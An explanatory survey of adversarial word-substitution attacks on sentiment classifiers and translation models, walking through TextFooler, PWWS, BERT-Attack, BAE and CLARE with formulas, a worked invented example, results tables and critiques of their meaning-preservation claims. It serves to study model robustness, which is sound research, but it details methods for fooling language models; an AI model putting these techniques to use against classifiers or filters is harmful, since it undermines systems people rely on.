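# Adversarial Word Substitutions in Sentiment Analysis and Machine Translation

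## What an adversarial text example is

An adversarial text example is a text that someone has altered so that a language system gets it wrong, although a human reader would still answer correctly. Researchers make these texts mainly to find out what a system relies on, but also for security, since people try to fool spam filters and similar systems. The most studied method is word substitution, which replaces a few words of the input.

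In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) give a typical example from their attack program, TextFooler. A film review in their test data reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." A recurrent neural network they had trained to classify reviews as positive or negative labelled it negative. TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the network then labelled the review positive. A person would be very unlikely to read the second version as praise.

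Write F for the model under attack (the victim model), X for the original text and X′ for the altered one. Jin and colleagues count X′ as a valid adversarial example if

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

where Sim scores how alike two texts are and ε is the lowest score the attacker will accept. In TextFooler a separate neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, and Sim compares the lists. Attacks normally start from texts that F classifies correctly, so a changed label is an error, provided that the right label has not changed too. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, write this proviso out as a third condition, H(X′) = H(X), where H is the label a human would give. No program can evaluate H while it searches. Attacks therefore enforce the similarity threshold and leave H to human judges afterwards, if anyone hires them. A test that an altered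 text must pass to count as valid, such as the threshold, is called a constraint.

### Why the image recipe fails on text

The idea came from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" for images that a network misclassified after imperceptible changes. They searched for the smallest change r to an image x that makes a classifier f return a chosen wrong label l: minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel in its legal range. Many of the resulting images were also misclassified by other networks, including some trained on different data.

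Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much cheaper recipe, the fast gradient sign method. The gradient of the model's training loss J shows, for each pixel, whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the loss. The method moves every pixel by the same tiny step ε in whichever direction raises it:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for the image and y for its correct label. In their best-known demonstration, the model labelled an image of a panda "gibbon" after a change of ε = 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The attack works because small changes to many inputs add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by εmn. With 150,000 inputs and an average weight of 0.01, the shift is 10.5, though no pixel has visibly changed.

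An attacker can't change text by an arbitrarily small amount, because a model processes it as tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, and no token lies 0.7% of the way from "good" to "bad". In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) tried the gradient sign method on a character-level classifier, using a short description of a Suzuki motorcycle. The label changed from means of transportation to company, but the description now began "bgaaeaTheaSuzukicDR-Z400aisaaadualepurposec". Altering only the most influential characters still produced garbled text, such as "afdual purboce".

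An attacker can't get round this by altering embeddings, the lists of perhaps a few hundred numbers that represent words inside the model. Those numbers can change by any amount, but *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) points out that an altered embedding corresponds to no word, so nobody could type it. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) concludes that, because readers can see every change to a text, attacks should look for changes that keep the meaning and the grammar. This is much harder to measure than the size of a pixel change, and much of the later argument is about whether attacks achieve it.

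### Two tasks and the models that perform them

A sentiment classifier labels a review and assigns a probability to each possible label. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) reprints a review that complains of terrible acting, a terrible plot and a terrible choice of actors. A classifier rated it negative with 78.0% confidence. An attack replaced five words, changing "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying" in three places. Those words are harsher, if anything, but the classifier rated the new version positive with 59.8% confidence.

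A translation model produces a sentence, one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source text x and the tokens it has already written:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · …

One bad token can therefore cause errors in those after it. A source sentence also has many acceptable translations, so success can't be defined as a changed label. An untargeted attack on a translation model is meant to make the output worse by some measure of translation quality, while a targeted attack is meant to produce a particular output. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) takes its running example from Wallace and co-authors, who wanted to force the token "22°C" into a German translation. The model handled "Save me it's over 100°F" correctly, but when "102°F"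 replaced "100°F", the German text gave the temperature as 22°C, a comfortable room temperature. Roth and colleagues note that a strict constraint on meaning would reject this substitution because 102 is not 100, though the translation is badly wrong for either number.

The victim models come from a handful of families:

- A word-level convolutional network (WordCNN) slides small filters over the text, typically three to five words wide, and classifies by the strongest responses.
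- A word-level recurrent network (WordLSTM, for "long short-term memory") reads the words in order and carries a memory from each to the next. The network in the TextFooler example is of this type.
- BERT, which Google released in 2018, processes all the words of a text together. The version that Jin and colleagues attacked has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. It learns from large amounts of unlabelled text first and from labelled reviews afterwards.
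- Encoder-decoder translators turn the source sentence into vectors with one network and write the translation with another.
- Large language models can do either task from a written instruction.

Most of the classic results concern the first four. Recent attack papers also target large language models. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) includes Qwen2.5 among its victim models, and *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) includes LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so even the newest papers test systems well behind current ones.

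Four collections of English reviews recur in the sentiment experiments. The figures for MR, IMDB and Yelp come from Jin and colleagues, and the figures for SST-2 come from Chen and colleagues.

| Dataset | Contents | Training texts | Test texts | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Single sentences from film reviews | 9,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| IMDB | Whole film reviews | 25,000 | 25,000 | 215 |
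| Yelp | Customer reviews; one or two stars count as negative, four or five as positive | 560,000 | 38,000 | 152 |
| SST-2 | Sentences and phrases from film reviews | 70,000 | 2,000 | 8 |

Text length matters because changing one word alters an eighth of an average SST-2 text but less than half a percent of an average IMDB review, which also gives the attacker about two hundred places to try a substitution.

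Embeddings feed the victim model, and attackers also use them to find replacement words. The usual measure of closeness between two word vectors u and v is cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Ordinary embeddings such as GloVe place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, and this includes opposites. Roth and colleagues give the example of "fast" and "slow", and swapping those would change the meaning that the attack is supposed to preserve. Many attacks therefore use counter-fitted embeddings, in which an extra processing step has moved synonyms closer together and merely related words further apart. A word's nearest neighbours in that space can then serve as its candidate set, the replacements that the attack may try.

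### What the attacker can see

A white-box attack has access to the victim model's parameters and can compute gradients through it. A score-based attack has access only to the output probabilities, and a hard-label attack only to the predicted label. Each call an attack makes to the victim model is called a query.

Authors use different names for the same kind of access to a model. Jin and colleagues describe their setting as black-box, though TextFooler reads the model's confidence scores. Guo and colleagues call that kind of access soft-label, and *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) calls it grey-box. It is safest to check what an attack reads from the model rather than rely on the name.

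An attacker learns much more from scores than from labels alone. Suppose swapping one word lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.97 to 0.81. An attacker who sees the scores knows the swap helped and keeps it. An attacker who sees only the label gets "negative" both times and can't measure progress until some combination of swaps flips the label. Guo and colleagues argue that hard-label attacks are still the realistic ones, because most commercial interfaces return no confidence scores. Queries also cost money, and a long run of nearly identical inputs may expose the attacker, so papers in this setting usually limit the number of queries.

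### Measures of success

Results tables mostly report two measures that are easy to confuse. Attack success rate is the share of the victim model's originally correct outputs that the attack turns into errors. After-attack accuracy is the model's accuracy after every test input has been attacked.

Take 1,000 reviews and a model that classifies 900 of them correctly. An attack flips 810 of the 900. Its success rate is 810/900, or 90%, and the after-attack accuracy is 90/1,000, or 9%. Now take a weaker model that gets only 600 right, of which the attack flips 510. After-attack accuracy is again 9%, but the success rate is 85%. The weaker model held out slightly better, and after-attack accuracy hides this because it also counts the 400 reviews that the model had wrong to begin with. The two figures are linked:

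after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Jin and colleagues cut a WordLSTM's accuracy on Yelp from 96.0% to 2.1% and reported a success rate of 97.8%, which fits the formula.

Unlike either of those figures, the perturbation rate measures how much of the text the attack changed. It is given as a percentage of words, which for the "contrived situations" review is three out of twelve, or 25%. Chen and colleagues average it over successful attacks only. This is reasonable, but the rate will be misleadingly low if an attack stops before succeeding on difficult texts. Enhos and colleagues also report the similarity between the original and altered text, the number of queries, the time per attack, and the change in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model rates the wording. An attack should be judged on several of these measures together, because a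 high success rate is easy to achieve when there are no constraints and the program can swap any word for any other.

### The first attacks on text, 2016 and 2017

The earliest attack was close to that unconstrained case. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, had white-box access to an LSTM that classified film reviews. For a word in the review, they computed which change in its embedding would lower the probability of the current label. They then searched a 10,000-word dictionary for the word whose embedding was closest to that direction of change, swapped it in, and repeated the process until the label flipped. On average they changed 9.18 words of a 71-word review, and the LSTM misclassified all 2,000 altered reviews.

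This showed that gradient methods also work on recurrent networks and discrete inputs, but it showed little about texts that a person would accept. The attack changed "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", and the authors left grammar and meaning to future work. The 2,000 reviews were also the network's training set. Its accuracy was 100% on those reviews and 78.21% on reviews it had never seen.

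Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, tried to stay closer to English. Their program ranked words by their contribution to the prediction, then deleted adverbs, inserted adverbs before adjectives, or replaced words. Replacements came from synonyms, from typing errors that happen to be real words ("good" to "god"), and from words that signal the opposite sentiment in general but not within a film's own genre. The accuracy of a convolutional network on IMDB fell from 74.53% to 32.55%. Without the genre words it fell only to 57.31%, so much of the drop came from the replacements least likely to preserve meaning. In one example, a review that called a vampire film "a real winner" was changed to call it "a real whiner". The average similarity score between original and altered texts was still 0.92 out of 1, an early sign that a high score does not guarantee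 that the meaning is preserved.

After the failure with the Suzuki text, the Liang group worked with whole phrases, inserting, misspelling or removing them. Adding the word "historic" to a description of the Uganda Securities Exchange changed its classification from "company" (99.7% confidence) to "building" (88.6%). In a favourable review of *Spider-Man*, the single word "boring", describing the previous summer, changed a word-level convolutional network's classification from 97.8% positive to 90.2% negative. Liang and colleagues also gave 23 students ten original and ten altered texts each, and the students classified both kinds about equally well (94.2% and 94.8%). The students marked 240 places as tampered with, but only 12 of them correctly. This is good evidence that the edits went unnoticed, but the researchers had made them partly by hand, taking about 15 minutes per text. Some edits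 also added invented facts, such as a film appearance for a light aircraft, which made the text false without changing its topic.

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) left the original paragraph intact and added a sentence at the end, because they reasoned that most edits to a sentence change its meaning. The task was to answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. For a question about the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the added sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model answered Jeff Dean instead of John Elway. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People who read paragraphs with one such sentence, picked at random, lost only 3.4 points.

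Jia and Liang drew a distinction from this that also applies to substitution attacks. A model is oversensitive if its output changes when the meaning has not, and overstable if its output stays the same when the meaning has changed. Their added sentences exposed overstability, because the models could not distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares its words. Synonym attacks on sentiment classifiers test only for oversensitivity, so a classifier that labeled every review positive would have an attack success rate of zero.

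## Choosing which words to replace and what to put in their place

The designer of a word-substitution attack has to decide which words to replace and what to replace them with. TextFooler, the score-based attack that turned "contrived situations" into "engineered circumstances", uses simple rules for both decisions. Most of the other attacks in this section keep its outline and change one or two of the rules.

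### TextFooler step by step

The program begins by measuring how much the prediction depends on each word. It deletes one word at a time, queries the victim model with the shortened text, and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. Write F_Y(X) for the probability of the correct label Y given the text X, and X∖w for the text without the word w. If the label stays the same after the deletion, Jin and colleagues define the importance of w as

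I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion flips the label to some other label Z, they add the rise in the probability of Z:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

The extra term can change the ranking only when there are three or more labels. A sentiment classifier usually has two. In that case, deleting a word that flips the label lowers the probability of the correct label to below one half, which is already a bigger drop than any deletion that doesn't change the label.

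Next, the program sorts the words from most to least important and drops stop words such as "the" and "when", because swapping those tends to break the grammar. It then works down the list, doing the following for each word:

1. It takes the word's nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, up to 50 of them, provided that their cosine similarity to the word is above 0.7.
2. It discards neighbours that belong to a different part of speech, according to an automatic tagger.
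3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and computes Sim with a Google network called the Universal Sentence Encoder. Candidates that score below the threshold ε drop out.
4. It queries the victim model with each text that is left.
5. If any of these texts flips the label, the program returns the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the swap that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and moves on to the next word.

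This is a greedy search, meaning the program takes the best swap available at each word and never reconsiders it, whereas genetic and other searches can revise earlier swaps.

The paper describes step 3 inconsistently. The prose describes comparing each new text with the original, but the pseudocode compares it with the text as altered so far. Under the pseudocode, every swap could pass the threshold even if the final text differed greatly from the original.

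### A six-word review by hand

Take the review "The plot was dull and predictable", and suppose that a classifier rates it negative with probability 0.94. All the candidates, probabilities and similarity scores in this example are invented. Deleting each word in turn gives:

| Deleted word | Probability of "negative" without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| plot | 0.90 | 0.04 |
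| was | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| dull | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| and | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| predictable | 0.45 | 0.98 |

Removing "predictable" flips the label, so the word's score is (0.94 − 0.45) + (0.55 − 0.06) = 0.98. After filtering out stop words, the attack targets "predictable", then "dull", then "plot".

Suppose the neighbours of "predictable" in the embedding space are "foreseeable", "unsurprising", "calculable" and "predictably". The part-of-speech check removes "predictably" because it is an adverb. The text with "calculable" has a similarity score of 0.74, below the threshold of 0.80, so the program rejects that candidate too. The classifier rates the review negative with probability 0.83 if the word is "unsurprising" and 0.71 if it is "foreseeable". Neither word flips the label, so the program keeps "foreseeable", which gives the lower probability, and then tries to replace "dull".

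Here "boring" raises the probability of the negative label to 0.78, while "drab" lowers it to 0.41 and "muted" to 0.30, both low enough to flip the label. The program chooses "drab" because it keeps the text closer to the original (a similarity of 0.91 against 0.84), and returns "The plot was drab and foreseeable". The classifier now rates the review positive with probability 0.59, although human readers would still see it as negative. The attack changed two of the six words, a perturbation rate of 33%, and made 12 queries: one for the original, six for the deletions and five for the candidates.

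### Results, and which steps matter

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 test texts from each dataset. The figures for film reviews were:

| Dataset | Victim model | Original accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | WordCNN | 78.0% | 2.8% | 14.3% | 123 |
| MR | WordLSTM | 80.7% | 3.1% | 14.9% | 126 |
| MR | BERT | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
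| IMDB | WordCNN | 89.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 524 |
| IMDB | WordLSTM | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 666 |
| IMDB | BERT | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |

BERT was only slightly more robust than the older networks. The attack succeeded on about 87% of the MR sentences and 85% of the IMDB reviews that BERT had classified correctly, changing roughly three words per sentence or thirteen per review.

To measure how much the importance ranking contributes, the researchers removed it and picked words at random. They replaced the same share of words and chose the replacements as before. BERT's accuracy on MR fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. So BERT tolerated near-synonyms for most words, and the attack depended on finding the few words for which it did not.

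The similarity filter mattered much less to the success of the attack. Without it, BERT's accuracy fell to 6.2% on MR instead of 11.5%, and to 11.2% on IMDB instead of 13.6%. The filter does remove some terrible candidates. In "a south of the border melrose place", the unfiltered attack replaced "place" with "mise", while the filtered one chose "spot". But many bad substitutions still pass. The full attack changed a review that called some computer-animated faces "very expressive" to "their computer animated face are very affective", where "face are" is ungrammatical and "affective" doesn't mean "expressive".

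Jin and colleagues also had two native English speakers judge the texts for each task. Shown a mix of original and altered MR sentences, the judges rated the grammar of the originals 4.22 out of 5 and that of the altered sentences 4.01. Their labels for the original and altered versions agreed in 92% of cases. They also rated each altered sentence as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.91. These are good ratings, but the sentences came from the attack on the WordLSTM. Fooling BERT took more changes, and nobody rated the film reviews altered for BERT. Since the labels differed in 8% of cases, a few of the "successes" were probably texts whose sentiment had become unclear to people as well.

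### Ranking a word by what can replace it

TextFooler ranks words by how much the prediction depends on them, regardless of whether they have useful replacements. It therefore tries important words first even when their substitutes are weak, and will change them for a tiny gain.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, closed this gap with an attack known as PWWS. Its candidates come mainly from WordNet, a database that lists English synonyms by word sense. For each word w, PWWS tries all the synonyms in the original text and picks the one that lowers the probability of the correct label most. Call that drop ΔP(w). It also computes the word's saliency S(w), the drop when an "unknown word" marker takes the place of w. The score that fixes the order of replacement is

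H(w) = [e^S(w) / Σᵥ e^S(v)] · ΔP(w)

where the sum runs over all the words v in the text. The fraction in brackets is a softmax, a standard way to turn a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. PWWS then makes the chosen swaps in order of H until the label flips.

In the invented example, suppose the marker has the same effect as deletion and the candidates are the same as before. The saliencies of "predictable" and "dull" are 0.49 and 0.32, which gives them weights of 0.23 and 0.20. In the original review, replacing "predictable" with "foreseeable" lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.23, and suppose replacing "dull" with "muted" lowers it by 0.42. Then H is about 0.05 for "predictable" and 0.08 for "dull", so PWWS replaces "dull" first, the reverse of TextFooler's order. It also replaces "dull" with "muted" instead of TextFooler's "drab", because it always takes the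 most damaging synonym and doesn't check sentence similarity.

The softmax makes saliency less influential than the method's name suggests, so the replacement order depends mostly on ΔP. Each saliency is a difference between two probabilities, so their exponentials never differ much. In the example, "predictable" has only 1.6 times the weight of "and", even though removing "and" doesn't change the probability.

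Ren and colleagues compared several orders for replacing words in IMDB reviews, using WordNet synonyms each time. They attacked a WordCNN with 86.55% accuracy and a bidirectional LSTM with 84.86%.

| Order of replacement | WordCNN after attack | Words replaced | LSTM after attack | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with random synonyms | 45.36% | 22.01% | 37.79% | 17.77% |
| Reading order, best synonyms | 10.00% | 15.06% | 3.57% | 4.34% |
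| Saliency alone, best synonyms | 9.64% | 14.38% | 3.93% | 4.68% |
| PWWS | 5.50% | 3.81% | 2.00% | 3.38% |

PWWS needed about a quarter as many replacements as its nearest rival against the WordCNN, but its advantage against the LSTM was small. Surprisingly, ranking words by saliency alone was hardly better than replacing them in reading order, even though TextFooler uses a very similar ranking and removing it made the attack on BERT much less effective. The experiments used different victim models, candidates and stopping rules. Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words fixed, whereas the reading-order attack could continue until the label flipped. Both show that careless choices waste replacements, but it is less clear how much a saliency ranking helps by itself.

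Six workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk also labelled the original and altered versions of 100 IMDB reviews for each victim model. They correctly labelled 98% of the originals and 93% of the altered texts for the WordCNN, and 93% and 88% for the LSTM. So a low replacement rate did not completely preserve the meaning, because some candidate replacements changed it.

### Synonym lists, adjusted vectors and sememes

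Each WordNet synonym matches a word in one particular sense, and PWWS doesn't check which sense the text uses. In a favourable review that called a film "funny as hell", it replaced "funny" with "laughable", and the LSTM changed its label to negative, as some people would. Elsewhere it turned "a great show" into "a big show". The attacks that Ren and colleagues used for comparison drew on the same synonym lists but needed more swaps, so they distorted the text more. One version of a review replaced "nose" with "nozzle", and another replaced "love story" with "honey taradiddle".

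WordNet also has no substitutes for most names and numbers, so PWWS has a separate rule for them. It looks for entities of the same type that never occur in texts with the correct label and uses the most frequent one, which is bound to be typical of the wrong label. In a hostile review that "gave this movie 1/10", PWWS changed the score to "7", presumably by this rule, and the WordCNN switched from negative to positive with 89.77% confidence. The paper presents this as a success with a single substitution, but a person who saw the 7 would also have some reason to change the label.

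Embeddings offer many more candidates than a thesaurus does, provided that someone has dealt with the antonyms. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, made the vectors that TextFooler uses. Their procedure starts from ordinary embeddings and lists of known synonyms and antonyms. With the distance d between two words defined as 1 minus their cosine similarity, it adjusts all the vectors to minimise the sum of three penalties:

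- **Antonyms too close:** max(0, 1 − d) for each antonym pair. The penalty disappears once the two vectors are at right angles or further apart.
- **Synonyms too far apart:** d for each synonym pair, so the ideal distance is zero.
- **Old neighbours lost:** max(0, d_new − d_old) for each pair of words that were close to begin with. This keeps what the embeddings had learned from ordinary text.

The lists contained 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, and the procedure took under two minutes on a laptop. Before the procedure, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in the GloVe embeddings included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Afterwards they were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". TextFooler needs its part-of-speech check to reject words like "afford", a verb that cannot replace the adjective "expensive".

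Counter-fitting raised GloVe's correlation with human similarity rankings of word pairs in the SimLex-999 test from 0.41 to 0.58. It raised the correlation for Paragram, a stronger set of vectors, from 0.69 to 0.74, still below the 0.78 that individual people reached. But it did not fix some pairs that were far too similar in the original Paragram vectors, such as "dinner" and "breakfast" or "groom" and "bride". An attack that relies on such vectors will therefore sometimes swap one member of a category for another.

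The other weakness is that each word has one vector for all its senses. Jin and colleagues list this among TextFooler's errors. In "One man shows the ransom money to the other", the program replaced "shows" with "testify", which is close to "show" in the sense of giving evidence. The part-of-speech check fails in a similar way when a word can be more than one part of speech. Because "biking" can be a noun, the program replaced it with "motorcycle" in "A man with headphones is biking".

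A third source of substitutes is HowNet, a hand-made database that labels the senses of over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, which linguists define as the smallest units of meaning. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) let one word replace another if a sense of the first has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the second. They replace only content words (mostly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), and the substitute must be the same part of speech. Their program reduces words to their dictionary forms to find matches, then restores the right endings. It picks the combination of substitutions with a particle swarm search instead of a greedy one.

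Zang and colleagues argue for HowNet as a compromise. WordNet has few synonyms per word and none for many proper nouns. With embeddings and language models, an attacker can get as many candidates as they like by loosening a threshold, but these include antonyms and loosely related words. HowNet covers more words than WordNet and should exclude antonyms. The argument is reasonable, but the matching rule accepts any sense of the original word, even one that the sentence rules out, so errors like the "testify" one remain possible. Sememes are also coarse enough that two words could share all of them without being interchangeable.

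### Letting a language model propose the words

WordNet, embeddings and HowNet each give a fixed set of candidates for a word, whatever sentence it appears in. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor". A synonym method may offer "broke" for "poor", while a method that takes account of the sentence would offer something like "terrible". Three attacks from 2020 therefore get their candidates from a masked language model, a network trained to fill a gap in a text using the words on both sides. BERT, before fine-tuning on labelled reviews, is one such model.

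Using BERT to propose replacements from context fixes the wrong-sense problem but can introduce antonyms. If the last word of "the food was good" is hidden, BERT may well propose "bad", which keeps the sentence fluent but reverses its sentiment. Opposites fit the same gaps, so checking for fluency doesn't rule them out. In sentiment analysis, an antonym changes the correct label, so a classifier that then outputs "negative" is right.

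BERT-Attack leaves the word visible when it looks for replacements, which reduces the problem of substitutes that fit the sentence but change its meaning. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "I like the cat". With "cat" hidden, "dog" is just as good a guess, whereas BERT tends to propose words closer to "cat" when it is visible. The attack hides words only to rank them, masking one at a time and measuring how far the victim model's score for the correct label falls. To find replacements, it runs the whole unmasked text through BERT once and takes the top K predictions at every position. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so for a word of t pieces, the attack forms all Kᵗ combinations of predicted pieces, ranks them by their probability under BERT, and keeps the top K.

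Against a BERT classifier on IMDB, BERT-Attack lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, with 454 queries per review. TextFooler lowered the same classifier's accuracy to 13.6%, but changed 6.1% of the words and needed 1,134 queries. BERT-Attack was also faster, taking 16 seconds per review compared with 42 for TextFooler, partly because it runs no sentence encoder during the search. In one negative review, changing "story" to "plot" was enough to make the classifier label it positive. In another review, the attack changed "highly recommend" to "inordinately recommend".

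Antonyms still appeared among the proposed replacements even when the original word was left visible. For sentiment tasks, the attack removes them using Mrkšić and colleagues' synonym resource, so it still depends partly on the older method. According to the paper, the proposals can still be antonyms or unrelated words. Three human annotators correctly labelled 91% of a sample of original IMDB reviews and 85% of the altered ones, a slightly larger drop than Ren and colleagues found for PWWS.

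BAE masks the original word, which makes its filters more important. It takes BERT's top 50 proposals, removes antonyms and words of a different part of speech, and requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.8. It can also insert a new word next to an important one, which is not strictly substitution. With replacement alone, BAE was weaker than TextFooler, reducing a BERT classifier's accuracy on MR to 44.05%, compared with 30.74% for TextFooler. Replacement and insertion together reduced it to 19.21%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that words proposed by BERT have less effect on a classifier built from the same BERT. BERT-Attack's results suggest this is a minor factor at most.

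Their human evaluation is more informative because it covers texts altered to fool BERT. On three sets of reviews, annotators recognised the intended sentiment in 90 to 96% of the original texts, 79 to 83% of TextFooler's versions and 84 to 85% of those made with BAE's replacements. BAE's texts also seemed more natural. In one of the sets they scored 3.91 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.17 for TextFooler's and 4.26 for the originals. For example, TextFooler changed "Our server was great and we had perfect service" to "Our server was tremendous and we assumed faultless services". BAE produced "Our server was decent and we had outstanding service", which reads naturally but is less enthusiastic about the server.

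The same experiment casts doubt on the sentence encoder that TextFooler, BAE and others use as a filter. Adding insertions to BAE raised the average similarity score on MR from 0.87 to 0.92, since insertions leave the original words in place. Yet annotators found those texts less natural, and they recognised the sentiment less often on all three datasets. An added word can change a review's sentiment while changing its sentence vector only slightly.

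CLARE goes further in both freedom and filtering. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, allow it to replace a word, insert one, or merge two neighbouring words into one. Each operation puts a mask in the text and fills it with a word from the candidate set

Z = { z : p(z | masked text) > k and Sim(X, X_z) > ℓ }

Here p is the masked language model's probability for z, and X_z is the text with z filled in. The threshold k therefore enforces fluency, and ℓ enforces similarity. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) reuses CLARE's values, which it gives as k = 0.005 and ℓ = 0.7. CLARE picks the word from each candidate set that most lowers the probability of the correct label. It first finds the best operation at every position, then applies these operations in order of effect, so like PWWS it ranks positions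 by the effect of the actual change.

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks against a BERT classifier with 95.9% accuracy, using Yelp reviews of up to 100 words. They measured perplexity with GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, and the original reviews averaged 51.5.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity | Added grammar errors | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
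| TextFooler | 77.0% | 16.6% | 163.3 | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| TextFooler with a GPT-2 filter | 34.0% | 17.4% | 90.0 | 1.21 | 0.73 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.8% | 10.7% | 90.8 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| CLARE | 79.7% | 10.3% | 83.5 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

The second row shows that TextFooler's success rate fell by more than half when the researchers made it reject candidates that GPT-2 scored as out of place. Much of its success therefore depended on awkward words. The classifier's errors are still real, since a person can often understand awkward wording, but the result weakens the claim that natural English can fool the model so often.

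In an ablation of CLARE on AG News, a set of news items sorted into four topics, the full attack succeeded on 79.1% of texts. Removing the similarity threshold raised the success rate to 82.4%. Removing the fluency threshold raised it to 95.7% but nearly doubled perplexity, from 86.0 to 162.8.

For this reason, success rates from different papers are not comparable. TextFooler left BERT with 11.5% accuracy on MR in Jin and colleagues' own test, but 30.74% in Garg and Ramakrishnan's. A stricter filter probably explains the difference, since the altered texts in the later test had an average similarity of 0.90, against 0.65 in the original. Dataset names can also be misleading. The "IMDB" texts in the BAE experiments average only 18 words, and only 100 of them were for testing.

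Crowd workers who compared pairs of altered news items judged CLARE's version closer in meaning to the original 56% of the time and TextFooler's 16% of the time, and were neutral on the rest. But when workers assigned topics to the altered texts, they chose the correct label at similar rates, 68% for CLARE and 70% for TextFooler. They chose it only 71% of the time for the original texts, so the test was too noisy to reveal much.

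Fluent substitutions can change facts without the reader noticing. In a news item about delivering "live television" to mobile phones, CLARE replaced "live" with "cable". The sentence still reads well and has the same topic, but it now describes a different plan. TextFooler's version contained "doing viva television", which readers would recognize as wrong. For the word "cybersecurity", which is missing from TextFooler's vocabulary, CLARE's candidates included "surveillance" and "cryptography". These words fit the sentence but have different meanings. Such changes may not matter for a topic or sentiment label, but they show that fluency is weak evidence that a substitution preserved the meaning.

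### What changes in an inflected language

A replacement word must also be in the right grammatical form. This is less of a problem in English than in most languages because English words have few forms. In Ukrainian, adjectives change their endings for gender, number and case, and verbs and nouns also have many forms. Mudryi and Ignatenko (2025), in *Precision vs. Perturbation*, adapted TextFooler and BERT-Attack to Ukrainian and had to rework how both attacks get candidate words.

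There are no counter-fitted vectors for Ukrainian. Ordinary embeddings did not work as a substitute, because the 15 nearest neighbours of the word for "good" included "not good" and "bad", and others were forms of the same word. Mudryi and Ignatenko therefore gave TextFooler a synonym dictionary with 15,000 entries. Because dictionaries list base forms, they used pymorphy2 to inflect each synonym to match the word it replaced. They checked similarity with a multilingual sentence encoder, since the Universal Sentence Encoder does not cover Ukrainian.

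For BERT-Attack, they used XLM-RoBERTa, a masked language model trained on 100 languages. They switched off the search over word pieces because recombining pieces in Ukrainian often attaches endings to stems that cannot take them. They also compared the base forms of words so that the attack could not replace a word with another form of itself.

The attacks lowered the accuracy of three classifiers trained to predict the star rating of Ukrainian customer reviews. TextFooler reduced the accuracy of Ukr-RoBERTa, a Ukrainian model, from 76.28% to 36.01% by changing 15.8% of the words. Two multilingual models fell from about 78% to about 50%. BERT-Attack lowered accuracy less, by 11 to 13 points, but it changed only about 4% of the words. Because the test has five possible ratings, a shift from five stars to four counts as a successful attack, even though it is a much smaller error than mistaking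 praise for criticism.

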